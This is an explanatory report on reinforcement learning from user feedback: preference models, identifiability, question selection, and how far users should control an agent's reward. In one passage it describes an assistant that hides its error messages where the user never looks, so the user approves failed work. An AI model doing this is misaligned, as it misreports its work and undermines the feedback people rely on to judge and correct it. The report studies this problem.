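# Should users shape an agent's reward when their own preferences are only partly known?

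## How a user's feedback becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it until high-scoring behaviour becomes common. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. A programmer can write that rule in one line for a board game, since the game already defines a winner. Writing one for a self-driving car, a household robot or a chat assistant is much harder. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the task itself.

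Engineers often learn an agent's reward from people, who compare, rate, correct or react to its behaviours. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems that developers have tuned with it.

The agent's own users can give the feedback, and there is a simple case for letting them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, write that what a robot optimises should ultimately be up to its user, not its designer. But users often cannot fully say what they want. A passenger can be sure that a ride felt unsafe without knowing whether the cause was the speed, the gap to the car ahead or the braking. An agent that learns from her reactions may mistake what she wants, and training will then reinforce the mistake. How much say she should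 have over the reward depends on how well feedback like hers works and what happens when it fails.

### From two rides to a reward

Suppose the car is still learning how to drive for this passenger, and after every second trip she reports which of the last two rides she preferred. A feature is any measurable aspect of the car's behaviour, such as its speed, its distance from other cars, or the number of times it brakes hard. The reward function turns the features of a ride into one score. Training changes the policy, which is the car's rule for choosing actions, such as when to brake or overtake. A reward model is a reward function fitted to data rather than written by hand. It is usually a neural network trained to predict people's feedback.

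The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

R(ride) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measured feature and each w is the weight this passenger puts on it, negative for things she dislikes. Basu and colleagues studied almost the same case. Their simulated car had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars, position in the lane and a penalty for driving in reverse, so learning someone's preferred driving style meant finding seven weights. Designers typically choose the features by hand (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*), so the passenger's comparisons determine only the weights. If she hates sitting between two lorries and no feature registers lorries, no choice of weights can express that. Katz and colleagues try to add such missing features by training a neural network to learn them from the same comparisons.

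Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Let speed, in tens of kilometres per hour, have weight +1 and each hard braking −1. Ride A averages 50 km/h with one hard braking and scores 5 − 1 = 4. Ride B averages 60 km/h with three and scores 6 − 3 = 3. Ride A is better by 1 on her own weights, yet she will not pick it every time, because people get distracted and misremember. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

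P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β at 1 for now, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. If she minds hard braking twice as much, A scores 3 and B scores 0, and that difference of 3 gives 95%.

The car does not have her weights, so the learning program uses the formula in reverse to estimate them from her choices. Suppose it starts with three candidates for the weight on hard braking, 0, −1 and −2, each with probability one third. A passenger with weight 0, who is indifferent to hard braking, would prefer the faster ride and pick A only 27% of the time. When she picks A, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of choosing A under that weight, then rescales the results to about 14%, 37% and 49%. Her answer makes a weight of 0 unlikely but leaves the probabilities of −1 and −2 fairly close.

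A neural network has too many weights for the program to list the candidates, so the program adjusts the weights until the passenger's collected answers are as probable as possible under the model. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score highly on the resulting reward model. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes this two-stage procedure. The passenger takes no part in the second stage. The policy trains on any errors in the reward model, and optimizing for high scores can lead the car to drive in ways that none of her comparisons covered.

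### The reliability parameter

The β in the formula measures how closely a person's choices follow her reward. At 0, she picks at random, with a 50% chance of choosing either ride. As β grows without limit, her chance of picking the better ride approaches 100%. For the differences of 1 and 3, that chance is 62% and 82% at a β of 0.5, and 88% and more than 99% at a β of 2. In this report, a higher reliability parameter always means more reliable choices, but the convention varies in the literature. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), on fitting a powered walking aid to its wearer, divides the difference in scores by a noise level, so a higher noise level means less reliable choices.

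In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) say that many researchers leave β, the assumed reliability of a person's choices, at 1 without comment, and they think this is a mistake. Setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low, because the program then treats a lapse of attention as a deliberate choice. Even for one person, no single value is always right. In a small pilot by Basu and colleagues, the average β was 1.6 when people only compared two drives and 5.65 when they also named the feature that decided their choice, though the second set of pairs may just have been easier to tell apart.

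β also can't be estimated from a passenger's answers alone, because only the product of β and the weights enters the formula. A passenger with strong preferences who chooses inconsistently gives the same answers as one with mild preferences who chooses consistently. Ghosal and colleagues address this with a calibration phase, in which people first give feedback according to a reward that the researchers already know.

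A more serious objection is that β describes random errors, and people's errors are often not random. A passenger who judges every ride by its last minute has a bias, and averaging over more rides will not remove it. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues this at length (a Boltzmann distribution is the general form of the choice formula above). Ghosal and colleagues offer a partial solution. They report that fitting β to real data improves the learned reward even when the errors are systematic. The fitted β is lower for a biased person, so the program draws weaker conclusions from her choices, which limits the damage from the bias but does not identify it.

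### Four ways for a preference to be partly known

The agent may have too little data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed people's ratings of chatbot answers, but had a median of six conversations per person and could estimate each individual's weights only poorly. This is the benign case, because more answers help and so do better questions. For example, the program of Basu and colleagues asks about the pair of drives for which the user's answer is expected to rule out the most candidate weights.

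Sometimes the user does not know her own preferences, because she has not yet experienced or considered the options. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying out ways to arrange a desk while a robot watches in order to help. If the robot is programmed to assume that she already knows what she likes, it will treat her most frequent arrangement as her favourite, when she may only have started with it. If the robot keeps restoring that arrangement, it can stop her from finding a better one. The robot can help by showing her arrangements she has not tried, but doing so also shapes the preference it is supposed to learn.

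A user may also know exactly what she wants but not see everything the agent does. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user never looks. She sees no errors and approves. Similarly, a passenger reading her phone gives full marks to a ride in which the car passed within centimetres of a cyclist. More feedback of the same kind makes the problem worse, because each approval reinforces the behaviour.

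Finally, the preference may change with time or context. A passenger may want a gentle ride after lunch and a fast one when she is late. Lindner and El-Assady object that most models of feedback in reinforcement learning are static, while people's knowledge, energy and circumstances change during the interaction. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, adds that the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, and that preferences can drift even while someone labels a long run of examples. Some driving research models these changes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses a reward that moves between modes, each with its own weights on the same five features, and *Drive My Way* (2026) separates a driver's long-term style from short-term instructions. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control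 in Autonomous Driving*, instead treat the passenger's preference as constant during learning, and note that a changing one would require a different model or giving less weight to her older answers.

These situations can occur together, and they look much the same in the record of a user's answers. The answers either fit no set of weights very well or fit a wrong set suspiciously well.

### What people say, what they choose, and whose feedback it is

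A stated preference is what a person says she wants, while a revealed preference is what her choices or behaviour suggest she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) illustrates how statements can be incomplete with a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover that she never thought to exclude. In the paper's experiment with lotteries, an agent that had seen people's earlier choices predicted their later ones slightly better than an agent with their written instructions (74% against 71%). Basu and colleagues also report from earlier work that people think they want autonomous cars to drive as they do but actually want more defensive ones.

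Choices are also imperfect evidence of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a theoretical model of media platforms, starts from the observation that platforms infer what users want from what they do, even though many users regret the time they spend there. Some feedback is barely a choice. Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, from implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, which a program has to interpret. The car designed by Mo and colleagues does not ask the passenger which ride she preferred. The design calls for a monitoring system to score her emotions, and the program assumes she preferred the ride with the higher average score. A passenger who spent a smooth ride on an unpleasant phone call would therefore be recorded as disliking smooth rides.

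User feedback here means feedback from the people an agent serves. Paid annotators also compare and rate an agent's responses, but they do so on someone else's behalf and are not affected by the result. A user knows what she needed, but she sees only her own case and may reward an agent for something that suits her and is bad for somebody else. Some research falls between the two. The 1,396 raters in Chen and colleagues' data were crowdworkers who judged replies to their own opening messages, but they wrote those messages for a study rather than for their own purposes.

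### Three degrees of permission

The most modest way to let users shape the reward is to let them adjust their own agent within fixed limits. In Mo and colleagues' design for a self-driving car, the passenger's reactions change the weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness, but not the weight on collision risk, which the engineers set. A separate program checks each planned manoeuvre and can override it. Chat assistants give users similar control through settings pages and custom instructions. Such limits need their own engineering, though. In simulation, the car's fallback and override manoeuvres sometimes broke motion limits that the ordinary planner has to respect.

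A wider permission lets a developer use user feedback as one of several signals for training a shared model. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. A developer can combine these ratings with annotators' labels or automatic tests and decide how much each should count. One person's rating then affects how the model responds to other users, though the other signals can outweigh it.

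At the far end, user feedback is the whole reward, so anything users cannot see or do not mind has no effect on the score. A content feed that ranks purely by predicted clicks comes close to this. Basu and colleagues' principle that the objective should be up to the end user also points in this direction, but their own car gives users much less control. The designers wrote its seven features and threw out candidate rewards that encouraged crashing.

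The evidence on how far users should shape an agent's reward varies in strength. A proof can show what feedback would reveal if people behaved as the model assumes, but not whether they do. Studies with people test that assumption directly, though most have few participants and short sessions. In a simulation, researchers write the true reward, so they can check exactly what the agent got wrong, but the simulated person makes only the mistakes that someone programmed. Records of deployed products cover many real users, but there is no true reward to check them against.

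## What theory says feedback can reveal about preferences

Suppose the car now scores rides on only two features, smoothness and the gap it keeps to the vehicle ahead, and has shown the passenger twenty pairs of rides. In every pair, one ride was a point better on both features. If she cares only about smoothness, her weights are (1, 0), the scores differ by 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula (with β at 1) gives her a 73% chance of picking the better ride. The scores also differ by 1 if she cares only about the gap, with weights (0, 1), or equally about both, with weights (0.5, 0.5). All three sets of weights predict the same answers, so more pairs of this kind would not show which set is hers.

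A different kind of pair would help the car learn which weights the passenger uses. Suppose a lorry pulls in ahead. In ride C the car eases off and follows closely for a while, and in ride D it brakes hard to restore the gap. Ride C is a point smoother, but its gap is a point shorter. A passenger who cares only about smoothness picks C 73% of the time, one who cares only about the gap 27%, and one who weighs both equally 50%. If the three candidates start out equally probable and she picks C, their probabilities become 49%, 18% and 33%. The car needs several such answers to be confident. Even if she picked the smoother ride five times in a row, there would still be a 13% probability that she weighs both equally.

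A better choice of question cures this ambiguity. Other ambiguities remain however many questions the car asks.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

A program that learns preferences from people's choices has to assume something about how those preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns her reward into actions, including her habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Recovering p and R from that policy is like recovering two numbers from their product, since 12 could be 3 × 4 or −3 × −4.

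Suppose the passenger picks the smoother ride every time. She may like smooth rides and choose what she likes, hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or not care and pick the smoother one out of habit. Her choices fit all three explanations equally well. The second sounds absurd only because of what everyone already believes about people.

Watching a user for longer does not help identify her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and show that for any reward, some planner still produces exactly this behaviour. Whatever policy an agent follows on her behalf, there is some reward that her behaviour alone cannot rule out and under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

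The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a description of any matching pair into a description of the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

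Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, though. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that outputs this policy regardless. Another gives a reward of 1 to each action she would take and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Both predict her behaviour perfectly and leave an agent no wiser about what would be good for her. The true pair also has a mirror image: reverse the sign of her reward, add an instruction to the planner that reverses it back, and her behaviour stays the same at the cost of a few characters of code. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.)

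Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones. Their reason is that a faithful account of a person has to state how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Physics gives a reason to doubt this. Physicists also explain their observations with two hidden parts, laws and starting conditions, and preferring simple explanations works well for them because the shortest description of events uses the laws. Perhaps the shortest description of a person's behaviour likewise uses her wants and her planning. But even then, Occam's razor could not pick out the true pair, which would only tie with the useless ones and would still have a mirror image about as simple as itself.

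Preferences are still knowable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, will allow an agent to infer the rest. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike, because it requires β to be positive. This requirement excludes the mirror-image passenger, who would otherwise fit the data as well as the real one, since the formula's predictions do not change if β and all the weights switch sign together.

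That assumption is hard to object to, but it settles only the sign. Most of the work is in describing how people err, and the results there are mixed. Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to infer rewards from behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019 and reported significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. If that holds generally, an agent can learn something useful from a roughly correct model of people.

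### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even with a correct model of the passenger and unlimited data, several rewards can fit her feedback equally well. Researchers then call her reward partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards each kind of feedback leaves open. They consider the ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose.

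Several ambiguities in the reward do not matter when the purpose is to find the best way to drive. Doubling every weight does not change which ride is best, and neither does changing the reward for events that cannot happen. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a situation s to the next situation s′. Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every situation, and γ is the factor, slightly below 1, by which the agent discounts later rewards. Ignoring the discount, this is like giving the car five points for entering a motorway and taking five away when it leaves. Over a complete ride the added points cancel, apart from a constant that depends on where the ride began, so the best way to drive stays the same.

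However, whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on how the learned reward is used. The overall scale of the weights matters when engineers add the learned reward to a fixed penalty for collision risk, because the scale then determines how much risk the car will accept for a given gain in comfort. The ambiguity between smoothness and gap is harmless on roads where the two always rise and fall together, but it matters once the lorry pulls in and they no longer do.

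A change of environment can also make a harmless ambiguity dangerous. Suppose the car learns by watching the passenger drive, and on dry roads a firm press on the brake ends in a clean stop 90% of the time and a skid 10% of the time. Her driving depends only on the average reward for pressing the brake. A reward of +1 for a clean stop and −9 for a skid averages zero, as does a reward of zero for both, so the two lead to the same driving on dry roads. On ice, where half of firm presses end in a skid, the first reward averages −4 and the second still averages zero.

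Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a program learns a reward from someone's policy and the consequences of an action then change, the learned reward may assign that action almost any value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what an action leads to, as in the braking example. Comparisons between individual rides do not have this weakness, since a passenger can compare a ride that skidded with one that did not. Skalse and colleagues also suggest reducing the ambiguity by collecting behaviour in several environments.

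Their most surprising result is that a passenger who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Someone who always picks the better ride reveals only how she ranks the rides. If a passenger's mistakes become more frequent as the rides get closer in value, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the frequency of those mistakes also reveals how much the rides differ in value.

The car needs to know these distances whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one route is usually excellent but occasionally awful, and another is always mediocre. Knowing that she ranks excellent above mediocre and mediocre above awful is not enough to choose between the routes. But as Skalse and colleagues note, the car can infer distances from her mistakes only if those mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly, and people's mistakes may not.

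### Why errors are not just noise

The biased errors that Lindner and El-Assady warn about can make a program confident in the wrong weights. Suppose the passenger cares only about the gap but is reading her phone, so she judges rides by how they feel. Asked about twenty pairs like C and D, she picks the smoother ride fifteen times. For a program comparing the two extreme candidates, each choice of the smoother ride multiplies the odds in favour of smoothness by e, about 2.7, and each choice of the longer gap divides them by e. After twenty answers, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong weights.

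If she had watched the road but chosen at random now and then, she would have picked the smoother ride between five and ten times. The program's estimate of her preference would have been less certain, but still in the right direction. Some systematic errors do almost as little harm. If a passenger tends to prefer whichever ride came first, the program can turn that bias into noise by shuffling the order. The damaging errors are those that coincide with a feature, because the program can't distinguish them from a preference for that feature.

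Lindner and El-Assady add that the pattern of errors differs between people and settings. A domain expert can judge situations that a novice cannot, and a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Using one β for everybody ignores these differences. The B-Pref benchmark simulates people who make systematic mistakes or give too much weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady welcome it but note that its designers did not base it on human data or research into cognitive biases.

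Theirs is a position paper, with no new data and no replacement for the formula. They also concede that the simple model survives because realistic ones would make learning harder. But other research supports their complaint. Skalse and Abate note that most programs assume people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural studies suggest that they discount the near future much more steeply. Programs can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the passenger chose the slow lane because the fast one was closed, a program with no record of the closure will infer that she likes driving slowly. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

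No model of human behaviour will be exact, so it matters how much error an inference about preferences can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models are wrong in most applications, yet few researchers had studied the consequences.

### Choosing the next question

A program can at least avoid wasting the passenger's time on pairs like the first twenty. The standard way to rate a question q is by its expected information gain:

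IG(q) = H(answer) − Σ P(w) H(answer given w)

The sum runs over the candidate weights w, each counted by its current probability P(w). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one of two answers has probability p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the uncertainty about what she will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, because she does not choose consistently. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing what she wants, which is the only part her answer can reduce.

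In the original pairs, all three candidates give a 73% chance of picking the smoother ride, so both terms are 0.84 bits and the gain is zero. For C and D, the candidates give 73%, 27% and 50%, which average to an even chance, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is the average of 0.84, 0.84 and 1, or 0.89. The gain is 0.11 bits, out of the 1.58 the program would need to settle on one of three equally probable candidates. If C and D differed by three points on each feature instead of one, the predictions would be 95%, 5% and 50%, and the gain would be 0.48 bits.

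These figures depend on β. If a program assumes β is 3 when it is actually 1, it calculates that asking about the original C and D would also yield 0.48 bits, far more than the passenger's answer can provide.

The formula compares questions of one type, but people can give feedback in many forms that take different amounts of effort. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robots are given their task but must learn which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way to the goal.

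The program first sorts situations into groups with similar features and asks about at least one situation in each group. It then compares the answers with its model's predictions and, in the next round, asks more questions about the groups where the predictions were furthest off. This measure uses past errors, whereas the formula above uses possible future answers. The program chooses a form of feedback based on how informative each form has been, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort answering takes, with a bonus for forms it has rarely tried. The person might approve or reject an action, correct it, pick the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe one. Some forms also let her say how serious the harm is.

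Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in four simulated environments, where it matched or beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects. But in a simulated city where robots could damage grass, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all the penalties in advance. The robot needed the fewest questions when it learned from corrections, but corrections require someone to watch it constantly. No fixed order of question types worked best in every environment, which supports choosing the type as the robot learns.

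The experiments do not show how well the method works with unreliable people, because Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, and they left user studies for later. Even when a question is well timed, some question forms can produce a false record because the program records judgments the person never expressed. When she picks the safer of two actions, the program marks the other as unacceptable, even if both were harmless. When she corrects an action, the program marks every action except her correction as unacceptable.

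### Asking which features matter

A car could ask a passenger whether she cares about smoothness instead of inferring it from many of her choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combine such questions with ordinary comparisons. A person says which of two examples she prefers, which one she prefers on each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. The program fits a single weighted sum of the features to the comparisons of whole examples and of single features. It also treats any feature she did not mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it swaps that feature's values between the two examples and records a second, artificial comparison with the same winner.

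This can resolve the original ambiguity without showing her a new ride. Suppose she picks the smoother ride, which also kept the longer gap, and says she chose it for its smoothness. The program swaps the gaps and records that she prefers a smoother ride with a shorter gap to a rougher one with a longer gap, which is the comparison between C and D.

Peng and colleagues tried the method with 36 people who chose between mushrooms described by six features, such as colour, weight and smell. With the same number of comparisons, models that also used the answers about features assigned higher probability to the best mushroom than models trained on comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers gave the participants a scoring rule to follow, so the experiment shows that people can report which features matter when they already know. It does not test a passenger who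 feels uneasy without knowing why, and who may name smoothness because it is easier to describe than the gap.

The artificial comparisons would magnify her mistake. If someone weighs smoothness and gap equally but mentions only smoothness, the program records a clear preference for C over D, even though she is indifferent between them. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair she saw, since a feature that did not matter there could matter elsewhere. Their method also assumes that preferences break down into separate features. They point out that this can fail, as when someone prefers a football to a basketball without any view on bounciness, colour or size.

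### What good questions cannot repair

Information gain measures how well a question separates the candidates a program already has, so it cannot show that the right candidate is missing. Suppose the passenger minds being close behind lorries, but none of the program's features captures this. After enough questions, the program will settle on some weight for the gap to the vehicle ahead, and its uncertainty will shrink just as it would if that weight were right. The car will then keep unnecessarily long gaps behind small cars and may still follow lorries too closely. Asking her which feature mattered helps only if the program lets her name a new one and engineers can then measure it.

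Choosing questions carefully cannot make up for a wrong model of how she answers them, either. If she cannot see the gap, the pairs that best separate smoothness from gap also mislead the program fastest. Asking her how reliable her choices are only gives the program more behaviour to interpret, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A program that picks each question based on the last answer also picks the order, so it may influence the preferences it is trying to measure.

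When ambiguity remains, the car can at least act cautiously. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, an overview of his research group's work, Brown (2025) recommends considering several possible rewards and choosing behaviour that hedges between them, instead of trying to identify a single one. Suppose ride E scores 4 on smoothness and 0 on gap, while ride F scores 1.8 on both. If the three original candidates are equally probable, E is worth 2 on average and F 1.8, so a car that maximises the average picks E. But if she turns out to care only about the gap, E is worth nothing to her. A cautious car gives up 0.2 on average and picks F to avoid that outcome. This protects her only against possibilities the program can represent, and neither score takes account of the lorry.

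## When an agent should defer to an imperfect user

A car that hedges between several possible rewards still has to decide whether to obey when its passenger gives an order that scores badly under all of them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a self-driving car should give way when its owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Most users fall between that owner and that child. They have a reason for what they ask, but may be mistaken about it or unable to explain it.

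Feedback raises the same problem with higher stakes. A misleading rating changes the car's reward and can affect every later trip, whereas obeying one bad order spoils only one trip.

### The case for letting the user decide

Engineers can measure how hard the car brakes, but only the passenger can tell whether the braking was unpleasant. She is therefore the best judge of how a ride felt, though not of what caused the feeling. She also has to sit through the next ride, which gives her a claim to decide even on matters she judges poorly, just as people may choose their own meals without knowing much about nutrition.

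Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, count this kind of control among the benefits of chatbots that learn from each user's feedback. They add that the benefit depends on how much power the user actually has, since critics have long argued that targeted advertising and recommender systems reduce people's autonomy.

If users do not shape the reward, someone else will, often a small group of paid annotators. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Five contractors supplied half the data in one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% in one at Anthropic. Annotators also have to guess what the user meant, and OpenAI researchers quoted by Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who has only read the prompt may guess wrong. A user who rates the answer to her own question does not have this problem. Han, Chen and colleagues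 (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on users' heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they argue that expert annotators with written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the best reply on the annotators' behalf in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being truthful or following the instructions, rather than report what they would like for themselves. They can judge this without sharing the user's tastes.

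This works less well for standards that depend on experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing annotators from the people a harm affects most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Comfort is an extreme case, because only the person affected knows how comfortable they are.

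### Answers that depend on the question

The case for deferring to the user assumes that she has a preference to report. But in *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) draws on two decades of research to argue that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than merely revealing one they already had. When researchers ask for the same preference in two ways that should be equivalent, the answers differ systematically.

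Suppose the passenger picks a smooth, slow ride over a rough, fast one, but says she would pay more for the fast one. If she has a single reward, at least one of these answers misrepresents it, and repeating both questions would not show which. A car trained on her choices would behave differently from one trained on the prices she gives, yet the engineers of both could claim to have deferred to her.

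One remedy is to ask again later. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. A car could therefore wait before asking about a ride and give more weight to opinions that last. But waiting removes only the shift that comes from making the decision. A passenger who gives different answers when choosing than when pricing may well still do so a week later.

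Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an AI system should try to learn those reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as comfort and punctuality, then weighs the standards against each other where she can, and finally acts on the result. Sometimes she cannot weigh them. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

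The Bradley-Terry formula cannot express that difference. If she picks each option half the time, the program gives both the same score. With β at 1, it then predicts that improving one of them by one point will raise her chance of picking it to 73%. If she cannot compare the two, her choices may stay the same, and an agent that acts on the prediction would be serving a preference she does not have.

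Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort in those tasks. On that view, a passenger's ratings are a reasonable guide for her car but a bad one for an assistant that helps her run her whole life.

### Wants that adapt to what is available

A stable, sincere preference can still be a poor guide. Elster's *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. In the title chapter, Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust those wants to what they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach, which is only one of the ways people adapt.

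Suppose the passenger has only ridden in cars that brake hard, and has stopped minding and rates every ride as fine. The car learns to give smoothness almost no weight and keeps braking hard, so she never finds out what a smooth ride is like. Elster objects to satisfying wants like hers on two grounds. If people's wants adapted completely to whatever happened, a rule to satisfy them would give no guidance, since any way of driving would satisfy them. It also seems wrong to call the result good enough, because the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would still have been better off with them.

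Some adapted preferences don't deserve this suspicion. Someone who stops enjoying speed after a crash has adapted too, and most people would call that learning. A fairer test is whether the user would keep her preference after trying the alternative and understanding how the preference arose. The car could brake gently for a week and then ask her which she prefers.

That test treats an adapted preference as an uninformed one, which makes the problem easier because the agent can aim for what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as only a partial solution, because people's preferences also change for reasons other than new information, as when someone takes up an art in order to appreciate it better or adopts a new way of life. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, so the agent needs some other reason to favour either. The choice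 is even harder when the agent's own behaviour caused the change.

### When feedback affects other people

The passenger's right to make her own mistakes does not extend to mistakes that affect other people's rides, and ratings that train a shared model change the service for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a company that asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but nobody asks the copyright holders. Han and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind. Users tend not to react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model trained on their reactions sometimes penalised correct refusals.

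Pooling feedback from different users can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that learning one reward from many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their positions in each voter's list and ignores how strongly the voter feels.

Suppose six passengers in ten like the car to follow closely and gain one point from it, while the other four find it frightening and lose five. On average, passengers lose 1.4 points when the car follows closely. If all ten always pick what they prefer, 60% of their answers favour following closely, and in a reward fitted to those answers (with β at 1), following closely is worth 0.4 points more than keeping back.

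Giving each passenger her own reward would fix this for comfort, but it wouldn't help the cyclist beside the car, who gives no rating. Where a shared model is unavoidable, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to combine people's judgments. For example, copyright holders could have a veto, or the person with the strongest objection could prevail in a serious disagreement. Someone other than the users then has to choose the rule. This supports limiting users' authority, but not handing it to annotators, who are no more likely to speak for the cyclist.

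### Limits, roles and open options

Kirk and colleagues would let users personalise a chatbot within limits that others set. The company that provides the model must block what is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. That company, or another that builds an application on the model, can add rules, such as requiring the chatbot to present several views on contentious topics. Users decide the rest but cannot undo these restrictions. A user might therefore have a rude or sarcastic chatbot but not a racist one.

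This settles who decides but leaves open much of what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues admit that they have no principle for sorting restrictions into levels, beyond the content that existing law forbids. They also expect enforcement to be imperfect, partly because anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt an openly available model to remove the limits. Limits on what a system may do also don't help a user whose feedback misrepresents her preferences within those limits. The passenger who has grown used to hard braking will still get it, because it is legal.

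Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It gives weight to her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse to help her harm someone else. It still learns her preferences, but uses them as information about how to help.

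Someone has to define what a good assistant does, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society. Developers would also teach the standard through people's judgments of good assistance, which may depend on the wording of the question as much as any other answers do. An assistant that can put a user's values ahead of her request also has to know those values, and if it has them wrong, it will be ignoring her.

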